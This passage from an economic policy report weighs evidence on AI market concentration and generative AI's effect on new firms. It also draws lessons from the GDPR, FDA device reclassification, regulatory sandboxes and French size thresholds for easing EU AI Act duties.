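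Catching up also takes much less computing power than leading. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's index in August 2025. Less than six months later, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored 148 with about an eleventh of the computing power, although Epoch AI calls its estimate of GPT-5's computing power speculative. The AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations warrant its heaviest duties. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 is above that threshold, while its estimate for Kimi K2.5, 5.8 × 10^24, is below it.

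Open models are also cheaper to use. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, according to Epoch AI. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that newer open models can do many of the same coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. Mozilla reported that by September 2026 the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on one index, at 60% of the price. It was two points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 30% of the price. Prices for a given level of ability have therefore fallen quickly, even if the newest models remain expensive.

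AI sales seem more concentrated than AI capability. Cloutier and colleagues describe OpenAI and Anthropic as a duopoly that open models have only begun to challenge, and put Anthropic's revenue at more than $65 billion a year. But Fireworks, which runs open models for other businesses, was processing 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026. That is twice what OpenAI's developer service handled at the end of March, though the OpenAI figure excludes ChatGPT and the next five months of growth.

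Much of this competition depends on a few companies continuing to give their models away. In July 2025, Meyers and Bourreau found limited evidence that developers were opening models early and closing them later. Since then, Meta, which used to publish its Llama models, has offered its Muse Spark model only through its own service. But Mozilla reports that a major American laboratory returned to open weights in the summer of 2026.

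The theory is therefore about half right. High fixed costs have limited frontier AI development to a handful of American and Chinese companies, but data feedback and network effects have not put any of them far ahead of the others.

### How generative AI changed the number of new firms

Generative AI also seems to have made companies cheaper to start. Bena and colleagues compared American industries before and after the second half of 2022, when the image generator Stable Diffusion and ChatGPT came out. They estimated how much of each industry's work AI can help with, using data on what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do, and split the industries at the median. The number of new firms rose over 20% more in the half where AI can help more. In official data for about 20 broader sectors, applications to start a business rose only 3.8% more.

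The new firms in exposed industries were smaller, but there were enough of them to raise total employment in new firms by 7%. More of them started in places with little venture capital. The data on Claude come from December 2024, after the increase had begun, so the new firms may have influenced the measure used to explain them. However, two older measures rank the industries in much the same order.

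*AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) divides China into 166,156 cells of about five square kilometres and counts more than 12 million new firms from 2021 to 2024. It compares cells where someone had filed an AI patent between 2010 and 2019 with other cells in the same city. After ChatGPT's release, the cells with AI patents gained about five more new firms per quarter than the others. That is about 51,000 firms a quarter, or 6% of all new firms in China. All the increase came from small firms, while the number of new large firms fell.

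Cai and colleagues also tested whether these places were simply more innovative in general. When they used other patents instead of AI patents, the effect largely vanished. When they assigned the AI label to cells at random 100 times, the average effect was close to zero. Still, some founders may have registered in an AI district instead of a neighbouring one, in which case the estimate of 51,000 is too high.

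*Firm Entry and AI Exposure* (Gallacher, 2026) has newer American data but a weaker design. Across 19 sectors, applications to start a business grew faster between October 2022 and March 2026 in those where AI can do more of the work, and the difference has persisted since May 2024. Across 83 narrower industries, the link appears only when larger industries are given more weight. Gallacher calls the results preliminary and cannot rule out other causes. Applications that mention plans to pay wages fell overall, so many of the new businesses may be one person using a paid chatbot.

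All three studies count firms rather than measure market shares. The number of new firms rose in both the United States and China, even though their AI rules differ greatly. This fits the view that technology matters more than regulation. But none of the studies compares the effect of AI with the effect of a change in the rules, and none covers Europe.

The new firms also depend on the leading model developers. Bena and colleagues found that, among American start-ups whose products rely on generative AI, only 1.3% build core models or similar infrastructure. Another company's models are essential to the products of 43.8% of these start-ups, and only 5.2% depend little on outside models. Generative AI may therefore be making the market for applications less concentrated while giving the few model developers more customers who cannot do without them.

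### When a minor cause decides who survives

Even a minor cause can decide whether a barely profitable firm survives. If the number of firms that the market for models can support falls from nine to 8.9, the ninth firm, which was only just breaking even, closes and eight remain.

The objection is much stronger for applications, and lower entry costs strengthen it further. Suppose AI tools cut the fixed cost of running a small application firm from 100 to 25, while a − c stays at 100.

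| Fixed cost | Firms without a compliance cost | Firms with a compliance cost of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 100, before AI tools | 9 | 4 |
| 25, with AI tools | 19 | 4.5 |

The AI tools more than double the number of firms when there is no compliance cost, but barely change it when there is one, because compliance then rises from 75% to 92% of a firm's fixed costs. So regulation can matter more to market structure as technology removes the other obstacles to entry. AI tools may also make compliance cheaper, for example by drafting technical documentation. If they cut that cost from 300 to 75, the market would have room for nine firms again. Testing a medical system on real patients would probably not get cheaper as quickly.

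One of Gallacher's results fits this objection. Finance and insurance is the sector most exposed to AI, but applications to start a business there rose only 6.7%, compared with 45.8% in professional services. Finance is also among the most heavily regulated sectors. But one sector is weak evidence, and founders in finance face other obstacles, such as the need for capital.

Several writers who consider regulation a minor cause accept that it can hold back small firms. Bradford agrees that the GDPR costs small technology companies more relative to their size, and that some may leave the market or never enter it. Meyers and Bourreau, who think competition in AI is already strong, still want the Commission to keep simplifying its rules so that compliance costs do not deter small firms.

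## Did Europe's data protection law concentrate markets and reduce entry?

The GDPR is the best-studied case of Europe adding a costly digital rule. Nearly every firm that handles personal data had to comply from 25 May 2018, so economists could compare markets before and after that date. They have looked for three effects: a larger market share for the biggest firms, fewer new products, and less investment in start-ups. A market can show one of these effects without the others, though people who cite this research often treat them as one result.

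### Websites and their suppliers

Most websites rely on outside suppliers to sell their advertising space, count their visitors or host their videos. A visitor's browser contacts these suppliers directly, which lets researchers record who supplies whom. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded these links for more than 27,000 leading websites. They scanned the sites just before the deadline and 13 more times by early December 2018, using a connection that appeared to come from France. A supplier's market share was its share of all the links between websites and suppliers.

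Within a week of the deadline, the average website had cut its suppliers by 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. Three quarters of that drop came within days. Concentration across all suppliers, measured by the HHI, rose 17%, from 145.7 to 171.0. The market was still very fragmented, equivalent to one with about 58 equal-sized suppliers, down from 69. But the figures for each type of supplier matter more, because a company that sells advertising space does not compete with one that hosts fonts.

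| Type of supplier | HHI before the GDPR | HHI one week after | Change from before the GDPR to December 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 348 | 436 | +6.3% |
| Hosting | 1,892 | 1,936 | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | 4,355 | −0.2% |
| Social media | 4,251 | 4,412 | −3.6% |
| Privacy compliance | 3,925 | 4,116 | +56.5% |
| All suppliers | 146 | 171 | +0.6% |

The one-week increase was 239 points in audience measurement and 161 points in social media. The Commission would normally look more closely at a merger that caused increases of that size in markets this concentrated. The small market for compliance tools, which the GDPR helped to create, became far more concentrated as it grew.

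Google and Facebook account for the whole rise in the overall index. Google's services rose from 28.8% to 31.9% of all links, and Facebook from 3.4% to 3.6%. Without the two companies, the index fell from 46.0 to 43.2. Websites that had used both Google's advertising service and a rival's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Both companies still lost customers. The share of websites using Facebook, for example, fell from 49.8% to 45.0%, but its rivals lost proportionally more.

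By the end of 2018, the average website had as many suppliers as before the GDPR, and the overall concentration index had returned to its earlier level. Of the four large supplier categories, only advertising, which regulators had criticised most, remained clearly more concentrated.

Competition may have recovered on its own, or websites may have noticed that nobody was enforcing the law. European regulators issued few fines of any kind in 2018 and none in this industry until December 2020, when the French data protection authority, CNIL, fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. Enforcement looked more likely in autumn 2020, when the advertising industry introduced a revised consent system, and in spring 2021, when a CNIL deadline expired. Johnson and colleagues found that websites cut suppliers and concentration rose again both times. This suggests that the 2018 result was not due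 to chance, and that a better-enforced GDPR might have had a longer effect.

The short-run result is convincing mainly because the drop was sudden. The researchers had no unaffected websites to compare with and only one scan from before the deadline. They are much less confident about the later months. Websites had been adding suppliers at about 6% a year, so even after returning to the old number, they could have slightly fewer suppliers than they would have had without the law.

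### Why websites kept the biggest suppliers

The data do not support the explanation that consent requests favoured large firms. Economists had expected this effect because people agree more readily to share data with a company they know. But the index rose by 25 points both among websites with a consent tool and among those without one, and few consent windows listed the suppliers.

Legal responsibility is a more likely cause. Under the GDPR, a website can be jointly liable for what a supplier does with its visitors' data. A small publisher cannot inspect 14 suppliers, so it reduces its risk by keeping the few it trusts, or those with the largest legal teams. Gal and Aviv (2020) had argued on theoretical grounds that the GDPR would entrench strong firms, partly by limiting data sharing between companies. Consistent with their argument, concentration rose by 19.3% among suppliers that probably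 used personal data and by 5.6% among the rest.

Larger suppliers' better products could also explain part of the result. A website that has to drop two suppliers will drop the least useful ones, which may often be small.

### The same market measured from America

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed more than 110,000 websites from May 2017 to November 2018 and found a much smaller increase in concentration. The HHI rose by 16 points, or 1.7%, from 951. Google's overall market share rose by 0.3 percentage points from 29.7%. Its largest gain was in analytics, where its share rose by 1.4 percentage points from 39.4%, while its share in video fell by 1.1 percentage points from 75.8%. Excluding Google, the HHI barely changed.

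The starting levels, 951 and 146, differ so much because Peukert and colleagues combine all of Google's services, while Johnson and colleagues count each as a separate supplier. If Johnson and colleagues combined them too, their index would be just under 900 before the GDPR. The increase would then be about 190 points, so counting by company widens the gap between the two results.

Much of that gap probably comes from where each study's data was collected. The larger study used scans from servers in California, and websites could treat American visitors differently from the Europeans whom the GDPR protects. It therefore mostly measures how far the law's effects spread abroad. Those effects reached even websites outside the EU with audiences outside the EU, which cut their requests to suppliers by about 2%, compared with almost 8% for European sites with European visitors. Online piracy sites,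 which ignore most laws, made no significant change, and this supports the view that the GDPR caused the cuts.

The studies also seem to disagree about which websites reacted most. Johnson and colleagues counted suppliers and found that popular websites, which had more to begin with, dropped the most. Peukert and colleagues measured percentage changes and found that most of the reaction came from websites outside the world's top 1,000.

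### Venture capital

Research on investment usually relies on difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one over the same period. Jia, Jin and Wagman used this method in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021) and found that, after May 2018, European ventures completed fewer deals and raised less money relative to their counterparts in the United States and the rest of the world. The effect was strongest for newer firms, firms that relied on data and firms that sold to consumers.

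Estimates of this effect have varied. *Venture capital invested in EU technology firms has fallen* (2018), by the American technology policy think tank ITIF, reports that a November 2018 working paper found 18% fewer deals and a fall of more than half in the money invested. That version of the study had only a few months of data. *Academic study shows European startup investments diminished in the wake of GDPR*, from the advertising trade site AdExchanger, gives the published estimate as a 36% fall in investment.

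Comparing Europe with America can exaggerate such losses. If each had 100 deals and investors then moved ten from Europe to America, Europe would have 90 and America 110. The gap would be 20 deals, although Europe had lost only ten.

Three of the same economists and a fourth later studied which investors had pulled back, using deals from 2014 to 2019 (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*). The number of European deals led by American investors fell by 21% relative to American ventures, and the money in them fell by 13%. Deals by European investors fell by 13%, but this was not statistically significant. A National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), reports that the loss of American money was about $1.6 billion a year and that the pullback weakened over time.

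A newer version of the paper, by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), has a stricter design that also compares industries that depend heavily on data with industries that do not. If the gap between Europe and America widened by 20 points in data-heavy industries and by 5 points in the others, only the 15-point difference would count as the GDPR's effect, because a general slump in European investment would have hurt both groups. With this method, financing rounds that included American investors but no European ones fell by 19.2% in data-heavy European industries.

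The 19.2% figure excludes rounds that Americans joined alongside Europeans, so it doesn't measure the fall in all American investment. In the April version, such joint deals had become about 37% more likely. Many American investors apparently stayed but let a local partner lead. European founders may lose something, such as an American lead investor's contacts, but total investment need not fall by a fifth.

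### Apps that left and apps that never came

The largest estimates of lost entry come from Google's app store. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps from July 2016 to October 2019. The store had 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017 and almost a million fewer a year later. About 100,000 apps disappeared in a normal quarter, but the number reached 600,000 around the GDPR deadline. New apps per quarter fell by 47%.

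Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study had overlooked Google's clear-out of its app store. Google announced minimum technical standards in December 2017, and in 2018 it began removing outdated apps on a large scale for the first time in the store's ten years. On a single day in late March 2018, nearly two months before the GDPR applied, the store lost more than 116,000 apps. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store had no comparable drop.

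This objection seriously weakens the figure for apps that left, and the study's own comparison by country weakens it further. Of the apps made in the EU, 42% disappeared within a year, but the share was between 38% and 50% in six other countries, including India, Japan and Russia. Either the GDPR affected developers everywhere about equally, or something else caused the apps to disappear. The data still show some sign of a GDPR effect, because apps that asked for sensitive permissions were almost twice as likely to leave within a quarter as apps that asked for none.

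The figure for new apps is more robust, because the number also fell by about half on Apple's store, which Google's clear-out cannot explain. But the decline began on both stores before May 2018, and by 2020 Google's store was gaining only about 60,000 apps a quarter, down from roughly 200,000. Janßen and colleagues argue that developers anticipated the GDPR, but a maturing market, in which most good ideas already have an app, would produce a similar decline. The fall of 47% is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the GDPR's effect.

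Developers' own reports suggest a smaller effect. In an October 2019 survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. These are shares of developers rather than of apps, and the survey could not reach anyone who had stopped developing apps altogether.

Some of the missing apps would have succeeded. The number of new apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as the 47% fall in new apps overall. Nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a cost that deters weak ideas also deters some good ones. From this, the researchers calculate that consumers will eventually lose almost a third of the value they get from apps. The calculation assumes that the GDPR caused that entire 47% fall.

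### Profits and the cost of data

Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022), in *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, studied firms in 35 industries, including industries outside technology. *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, a commentary by Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026) for the think tank Brookings, summarises a study with the same design that covered firms in 61 countries. Firms that depended heavily on EU markets lost an average of 8% of their profits and 2% of their sales. Small technology firms did worse, while large IT providers had no significant decline.

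Frey and Presidente published a smaller estimate in 2024. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), they found that technology firms' profits fell by about 2.1% but their sales did not fall. Smaller firms again bore more of the burden.

If sales held up, few customers can have moved to larger competitors by then. The result supports the claim that compliance costs weigh more on small firms, but it does not show that markets became more concentrated. Lower profits could still concentrate markets later, once some small firms run out of money.

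Demirer and colleagues (2024), whose results appear in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, found that European firms also cut data storage by 26% and processing by 15% relative to American ones, as if data had become 22% more expensive. Draghi gives a similar figure of about 20%. Silicon Continent, a newsletter critical of EU regulation, says the storage figure refers to two years after the GDPR took effect.

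### Results over longer periods

Most of this research ends in 2018 or 2019. *Privacy Regulation and R&D Investments* (Koski, 2025) covers a longer period, 2013 to 2023, but studies pharmaceuticals and biotechnology rather than the internet. It follows the world's biggest research spenders in those industries, using the fact that data protection laws took effect at different times in different places. Research spending fell significantly under stricter laws and was still lower in the fourth year. These companies are very large, so the costs do not fall only on small firms. Smaller rivals might even catch up if the leaders cut research, but the study does not test that.

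*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) covers 6,286 websites for 18 months after the law took effect and finds that usage per website fell on average. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a review of research on web tracking, concludes that the structure of the tracking industry is largely unchanged, although the GDPR may have made it more concentrated. The review's evidence on concentration comes from studies of 2018.

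Literature reviews mostly report harm to firms. Yun (2024) reviewed 31 studies in *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe’s Privacy Regulation (GDPR)* and found modest gains in privacy, less start-up activity and more concentration. Garrett Johnson, who led the study of website suppliers, writes in a review excerpted by The Living Library that economists have "largely—though not universally—documented harms to firms". One exception is a 2021 study by Zhuo and colleagues, which found no effect on how internet networks connect to each other.

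If many of the thirty-one studies cover the same few months and industries, they also amount to fewer than thirty-one independent tests. Economists have studied online advertising closely because browsers leave a public record of it, and advertising depends on personal data more than almost any other business. CNIL (2025) warns that studies of single sectors can overestimate the costs and says that nobody has confirmed an estimate for the whole economy. CNIL enforces the GDPR, so it has an interest in the answer, but its point about sectors is sound.

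### Three effects that did not occur together

| Market | Concentration | Entry and exit | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website suppliers | Rose, then mostly returned to its old level | Almost no net change | Not measured |
| Apps | Probably rose little | Far fewer new apps, disputed cause | Not measured |
| Technology start-ups | Not measured | Not measured directly | Fell, especially from American investors acting alone |

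Concentration rose among website suppliers, although hardly any closed. Over the second half of 2018, new suppliers added about 2% to the number of links between websites and suppliers, and departing suppliers removed about 2%. The big suppliers' share grew because websites stopped using small suppliers that nevertheless stayed in business.

The pattern for apps was nearly the reverse. About a third of them left the market, but they had accounted for only 3.3% of all usage. If their users had spread over the remaining apps in proportion to size, the HHI would have risen by only about 7%, for example from 100 to 107.

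Fewer venture deals do not necessarily mean fewer competitors, because a start-up can also grow from its own sales, borrow, or find a European investor. Lost investment is more likely to affect competition years later, because a firm that might have challenged Google does not exist. No study has followed the affected start-ups for that long.

The evidence therefore supports the fixed-cost argument for lighter rules, but unevenly. The GDPR probably deterred some new products and some investors, and small technology firms paid more relative to their size. There is much less evidence that it gave the largest companies permanent control of markets.

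### From data protection to AI rules

The GDPR covers personal data in almost any business, whereas the AI Act's heavy duties apply only to particular uses, such as scoring exams. The GDPR's average effect across thousands of websites or apps is therefore weak evidence of how the AI Act affects the few companies that sell exam-scoring software.

The mechanism that helped Google may also work differently under the AI Act. The GDPR makes it risky for one company to pass data to another, so *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) expects the law to push firms to use data in-house and to favour companies that deal directly with consumers over third-party advertising firms. But the AI Act requires some suppliers to give information to the firms that build on their systems, which should make it easier to buy from outside.

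A hospital choosing diagnostic software might still prefer a large supplier, as those websites did. It cannot test ten products thoroughly, and it knows that a large supplier will be around to help if something goes wrong. A conformity assessment could weaken this preference by certifying the small supplier's product too, if hospitals trust the assessment. Websites in 2018 had no similar assessment to rely on when judging whether a small advertising firm obeyed the law.

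The AI Act could reduce entry more than the GDPR in one respect, because a provider of a high-risk system must pay for its assessment before it has any customers. Under the GDPR, a developer could launch an app in 2018 and sort out the privacy paperwork afterwards, as many evidently did.

The evidence on penalties is the most applicable to AI regulation, because fines under both the GDPR and the AI Act depend on worldwide turnover. Johnson and colleagues found that websites with a small share of European visitors cut about twice as many suppliers as websites with mostly European visitors. A site with 5% of its audience in Europe risked a fine based on all its revenue to earn a small part of it. An American or Korean company with few European customers would have the same reason to be cautious with a high-risk AI system, or to keep it out of Europe. Peukert and colleagues expected the first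 draft of the AI Act to influence firms abroad because it combined high fines with worldwide reach. Lower fine ceilings for small and mid-sized firms reduce this risk only for those firms.

Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen advise against generalising from the GDPR to technology rules in general. They find stronger evidence, across several industries, that unclear or changing rules deter investment. They think some of the harm that economists blame on the GDPR came from firms not knowing how to comply, and that a better-explained law with the same duties would have done less damage.

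### From adding a rule to removing one

Even a perfect estimate of what the GDPR did in 2018 would not show what relaxing it would do now. A developer whose app will earn another €10,000 will close it if compliance costs €15,000. If lawmakers repeal the rule three years later, reviving the app might cost €12,000 because phones and software have changed, so it would stay closed. Another developer has an idea for an app that would cost €30,000 to build and earn €40,000. The same compliance cost makes that app unprofitable, and repeal makes it profitable again. Repeal can therefore bring in new firms without bringing back the old ones, and firms that have already complied would not recover what they spent.

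The data come closest to showing a reversal in the second half of 2018, when websites seem to have stopped fearing enforcement. The number of suppliers per website recovered fully, and the rise in market concentration reversed within about six months. But only a third of the broken links between websites and suppliers were restored, so a small supplier that had lost a customer usually did not win it back. Most of the growth came from new links to other existing suppliers.

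A repeal would save companies only the compliance costs that recur. PPC Land's *How Europe's privacy gamble is costing billions in lost tech investment* cites estimates that European companies spend about €16 billion a year on GDPR compliance. A firm could in principle cut its ongoing spending on staff and legal advice, but it couldn't recover the money it spent redesigning a database in 2018.

Many firms would keep following the GDPR's current rules even if Europe loosened them. Brazil, Japan, South Korea and several American states have modelled privacy laws on the GDPR, and multinational companies often apply European standards everywhere to avoid running separate systems. Business customers who began asking for proof of compliance after 2018 may continue to do so. A start-up that sells only to consumers in Europe would have the most freedom to use the looser rules.

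Investors have adapted as well. If American investors have already returned to some of the deals they avoided in 2018, or have found local partners, relaxing the GDPR can reverse only the remaining loss of investment, which nobody has measured since 2019.

These problems are smaller for the AI Act's high-risk duties, because the duties have not yet started to apply. Postponing them is more like not adding a rule than removing one, and few firms have yet closed a product or rebuilt a system because of them. The effect of a postponement depends more on how far ahead founders and investors look. App developers seem to have held back before the GDPR applied, whereas venture investors reacted much less to its adoption in 2016 than to its start in 2018. If founders of AI companies behave like the app developers, many will ignore a postponement to December 2027, since a product they start building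 today would earn most of its money after that date. If their investors behave as they did in 2018, they will keep investing for another year, and the fall in investment will come at the new deadline instead.

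## Does removing or easing rules bring in new firms? Evidence from other industries

The GDPR studies compare markets before and after the regulation took effect. A few economists have studied the opposite change, in which a government lifted a requirement, guided selected firms through it, or applied it only to firms above a certain size. None of these cases involves the AI Act, but they are closer to the Omnibus than the GDPR is, because the GDPR added duties.

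### Medical devices moved to a lighter class

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes. Makers of Class III devices, the riskiest, generally need clinical evidence and FDA approval before they can sell. Class II makers usually have to show only that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and Class I makers generally just register their facilities. In a survey of 204 mostly early-stage firms, meeting FDA requirements cost an average of $75 million for a Class III device and $24 million for a Class II.

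The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of medical device to a lower regulatory class. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) used these moves to measure how approval costs affect competition. Rogers used a difference-in-differences design to compare the device types that moved with similar ones that did not, such as types with a similar number of patents over the previous five years. The two groups had followed similar trends for a decade before the change. Rogers left out moves that manufacturers had petitioned for, because patenting jumped in the year the FDA announced them.

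| Outcome | Class III to Class II (12 device types) | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| New firms submitting devices to the FDA | +600% | Not measurable, as Class I needs no submission |
| New firms filing patents | +164% to +284% | +72% |
| Established firms entering the device type | About a fivefold increase | No clear change |
| Patents | More than doubled | +62%, but not significant in the preferred comparison |
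| Price of outpatient procedures using the device | No clear change | −32% |
| Serious injuries and deaths | No clear change | Fell sharply |

The 600% increase starts from a very low base. A typical Class III device type gained about one new maker every ten years before the move and about seven every ten years afterwards. Across all 12 types, that is roughly seven extra firms a year. A few more suppliers can matter a lot to a hospital that had only two or three. But established companies entered too, and Rogers did not measure market shares, so the effect on concentration is unknown.

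Firms with the least experience of FDA delays responded most strongly, submitting about 850% more new devices, compared with about 50% more from the most experienced firms. Rogers also checked whether the new firms were subsidiaries of large companies, and found that only one of 20 new makers of spinal implants was. This is good support for the fixed-cost argument, and it suggests that part of the barrier was needing to know how to deal with the regulator.

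The result for prices is less certain. Rogers had no long record of device prices, so he used what insurers paid for procedures and had a language model match devices to procedures. The 32% fall covers only 15 device types. When human coders did the matching, which covered more types, the fall was about 14%.

### Why safety improved, and for whom

Hospitalisations linked to the devices fell by 61% to 71% after the move from Class II to Class I. Rogers attributes the fall to a greater risk from lawsuits. In the 1990s, a manufacturer could often defend itself in court by showing that the FDA had cleared its device. Class I devices have no such clearance, so their makers had more to lose from an unsafe product. When the FDA eased the rules in 2015 for devices whose makers had already lost that defence, safety did not improve.

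Large companies accounted for most of the gain in safety. A small firm can go bankrupt instead of paying full damages, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less. This complicates the case for lighter rules, because the small firms they attract are the ones lawsuits deter least. Rogers suggests requiring small manufacturers to carry liability insurance.

Fiedler, in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, doubts the safety figures. The FDA's database began including reports from hospitals in 1991, from distributors in 1993 and from manufacturers in 1996, and many of the moves to Class I happened around then. If reporting changed differently for the devices that moved, part of the apparent improvement in safety could come from that change. Fiedler discussed an earlier version of the study, and Rogers has since added other measures, including the share of all reports that concern serious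 harm. The figures for entry do not depend on this database.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Moving a device to a lighter class is like taking an AI use off the high-risk list. The Omnibus did this only in marginal cases, and for most listed uses it only delayed the duties. A device maker could plan around Class II requirements for the whole life of its product, but a maker of CV-sorting software still faces the full duties from December 2027.

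The savings also differ in size. Going by the survey averages, moving from Class III to Class II saved a device maker about $51 million, more than 200 times a compliance bill of €200,000. The FDA must also approve a Class III device before it can be sold. Ahern (2025) points out in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* that the AI Act does not require public authorities to evaluate and authorise high-risk systems in this way. Removing a smaller obstacle would probably bring in fewer firms, although a small software company might find €200,000 as hard to raise as a device maker finds $51 million.

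The biggest difference between these devices and AI hiring tools is age. The FDA chose established devices that it considered relatively safe for their class, and Fiedler expects that the Class III results would not apply to the devices that stayed in that class. Rogers also found that safety improved more the longer a device type had been on the market. Moves out of Class III were estimated to reduce serious harm only after a device type had been on the market for about 30 years, and moves out of Class II only after 63 years. Hiring tools built on large language models are only a few years old, and their makers are still discovering how they fail. So the study gives some reason to expect lighter duties to bring in AI firms, but no reason to expect their products to be as safe.

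### Britain's financial sandbox

Regulators can also leave a rule in place and help firms comply with it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced the first regulatory sandbox in 2015. The sandbox lets selected financial start-ups test a product on a limited number of customers for six months under a restricted licence. A case officer guides each firm through the rules and the paperwork for a full licence.

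*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) studies the 118 firms in the first five groups that the FCA admitted to its sandbox, between 2016 and 2019. It compares firms already in the sandbox with firms that would enter later. After entry, firms raised about 15%, or $700,000, more capital, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. A comparison with similar firms that never entered gave almost the same increase in capital. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) also reports that firms in the sandbox were more likely to survive and filed more patents.

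Small and young firms gained most, and more of the money came from foreign and first-time investors, who know least about a start-up. The effect was strongest in the first six months and no longer significant after a year. This pattern suggests investors treated admission as a sign of quality. Firms whose chief executives had a background in financial law gained less, probably because they needed the case officer's help less.

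*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) examined the same five groups and found no clear gain for participants. Firms in the sandbox had more employees than similar firms outside it and were more likely to raise money, but they did no better after entering than before. Hellmann and colleagues conclude that the FCA mainly picked better firms. Their main fundraising sample has only 38 sandbox companies, too few to rule out a 15% rise in the amount raised. A 50% rise in the probability of raising any money is harder to reconcile with their results.

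They did find an effect on the rest of the industry. For each company that entered the sandbox, the number of new high-growth start-ups in the same industry was about 9% higher two quarters later. Other founders could copy a solution the regulator had already accepted. For example, one crowdfunding platform agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms could expect the same treatment.

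This result is the most relevant to competition, but it is fragile. It covers 23 industries, and the increase was clear in only one or two of the quarters tested. Britain also introduced open banking in 2018, which made large banks share customer data with rivals and could have attracted start-ups to the same industries. Still, the increase did not appear in the year before a company entered the sandbox, which is some evidence that the sandbox came first.

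The Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) gives a much larger figure, reporting that firms that completed testing in the British sandbox received 6.6 times more investment than their peers. Selecting promising firms and then counting only those that finish would produce a large gap even if the sandbox had no effect.

### What Europe's AI sandboxes offer

The AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox or join another country's. Small firms can join for free. Authorities cannot fine a participant under the Act if it follows their guidance in good faith, though it remains liable for any damage it causes. Participants may also reuse personal data for projects in the public interest, under strict conditions. They can use their sandbox paperwork as evidence of compliance.

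However, Ahern notes that the sandboxes cannot relax the Act's requirements, and that completing one does not create a presumption that the system complies. The European AI Forum had asked for that presumption. Providers can gain the presumption by following the official technical standards, so once these exist, some firms may see little reason to spend months working with a regulator in a sandbox.

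If Cornelli and colleagues are right about why the British sandbox worked, relaxed rules may not be essential. Investors seem to have valued the regulator's selection of firms, and inexperienced founders seem to have valued its advice. But under the AI Act, authorities must offer "broad and equal access" to sandboxes and keep up with demand. Admitting more firms would give more of them advice, but investors would learn less about each firm from its admission.

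So far, hardly any firms have had the chance to join an AI regulatory sandbox. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, cites Ahern's count from August 2025. Spain had a working sandbox, five countries were building one, four had said they would, and 16 had not announced plans. The Future of Life Institute had already described Denmark's as operational that May, so the number depends on what counts as operational.

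EU countries originally had until August 2026 to set up AI regulatory sandboxes. When lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to move the deadline to August 2027, only one of the 27 countries had a working sandbox, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. If every member state ran one of that size, 324 systems could take part at a time.

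Spain's authority also used the experience to publish compliance guidelines in December 2025. Firms outside the sandbox can read them, and Hellmann and colleagues' results suggest that such spillovers may encourage entry more than the help participants receive. The spillovers are less useful if 27 authorities interpret the Act differently. Ahern warns that companies might then shop around for the most convenient sandbox.

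In September 2026, the Commission proposed a recommendation to align national practice on regulatory sandboxes. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes the proposal as an attempt to simplify rules from the bottom up. In early December, member states agreed common principles that allow temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, according to the Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). But a recommendation is not binding and cannot add exemptions to the AI Act.

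### Relief that stops at a size limit

Sandboxes help a few firms at a time, while the AI Act's simplified forms and lower fine ceilings help every firm below a certain size. Firms that grow past that size lose both benefits.

France has a well-studied limit of this kind at 50 employees. Companies that reach it must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. Many firms stop just short of 50. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) uses tax and patent records of 182,347 companies from 1994 to 2007 to examine whether such firms also innovate less.

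The share of companies with a patent rose steadily with size but dipped just below 50 employees. Because firms of different sizes can differ in many ways, Aghion and colleagues also studied how 20,640 exporting manufacturers responded when foreign demand for their products grew. On average, these firms patented more about two years later. Firms with 45 to 49 employees did not, apparently because they had little to gain from an invention that would push them over the 50-employee limit.

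Using a model fitted to these data, Aghion and colleagues estimate that the French rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%. In an earlier version of the paper, they attribute about four fifths of the loss to less innovation per firm, and the rest to lower entry and to small firms making up too much of the economy.

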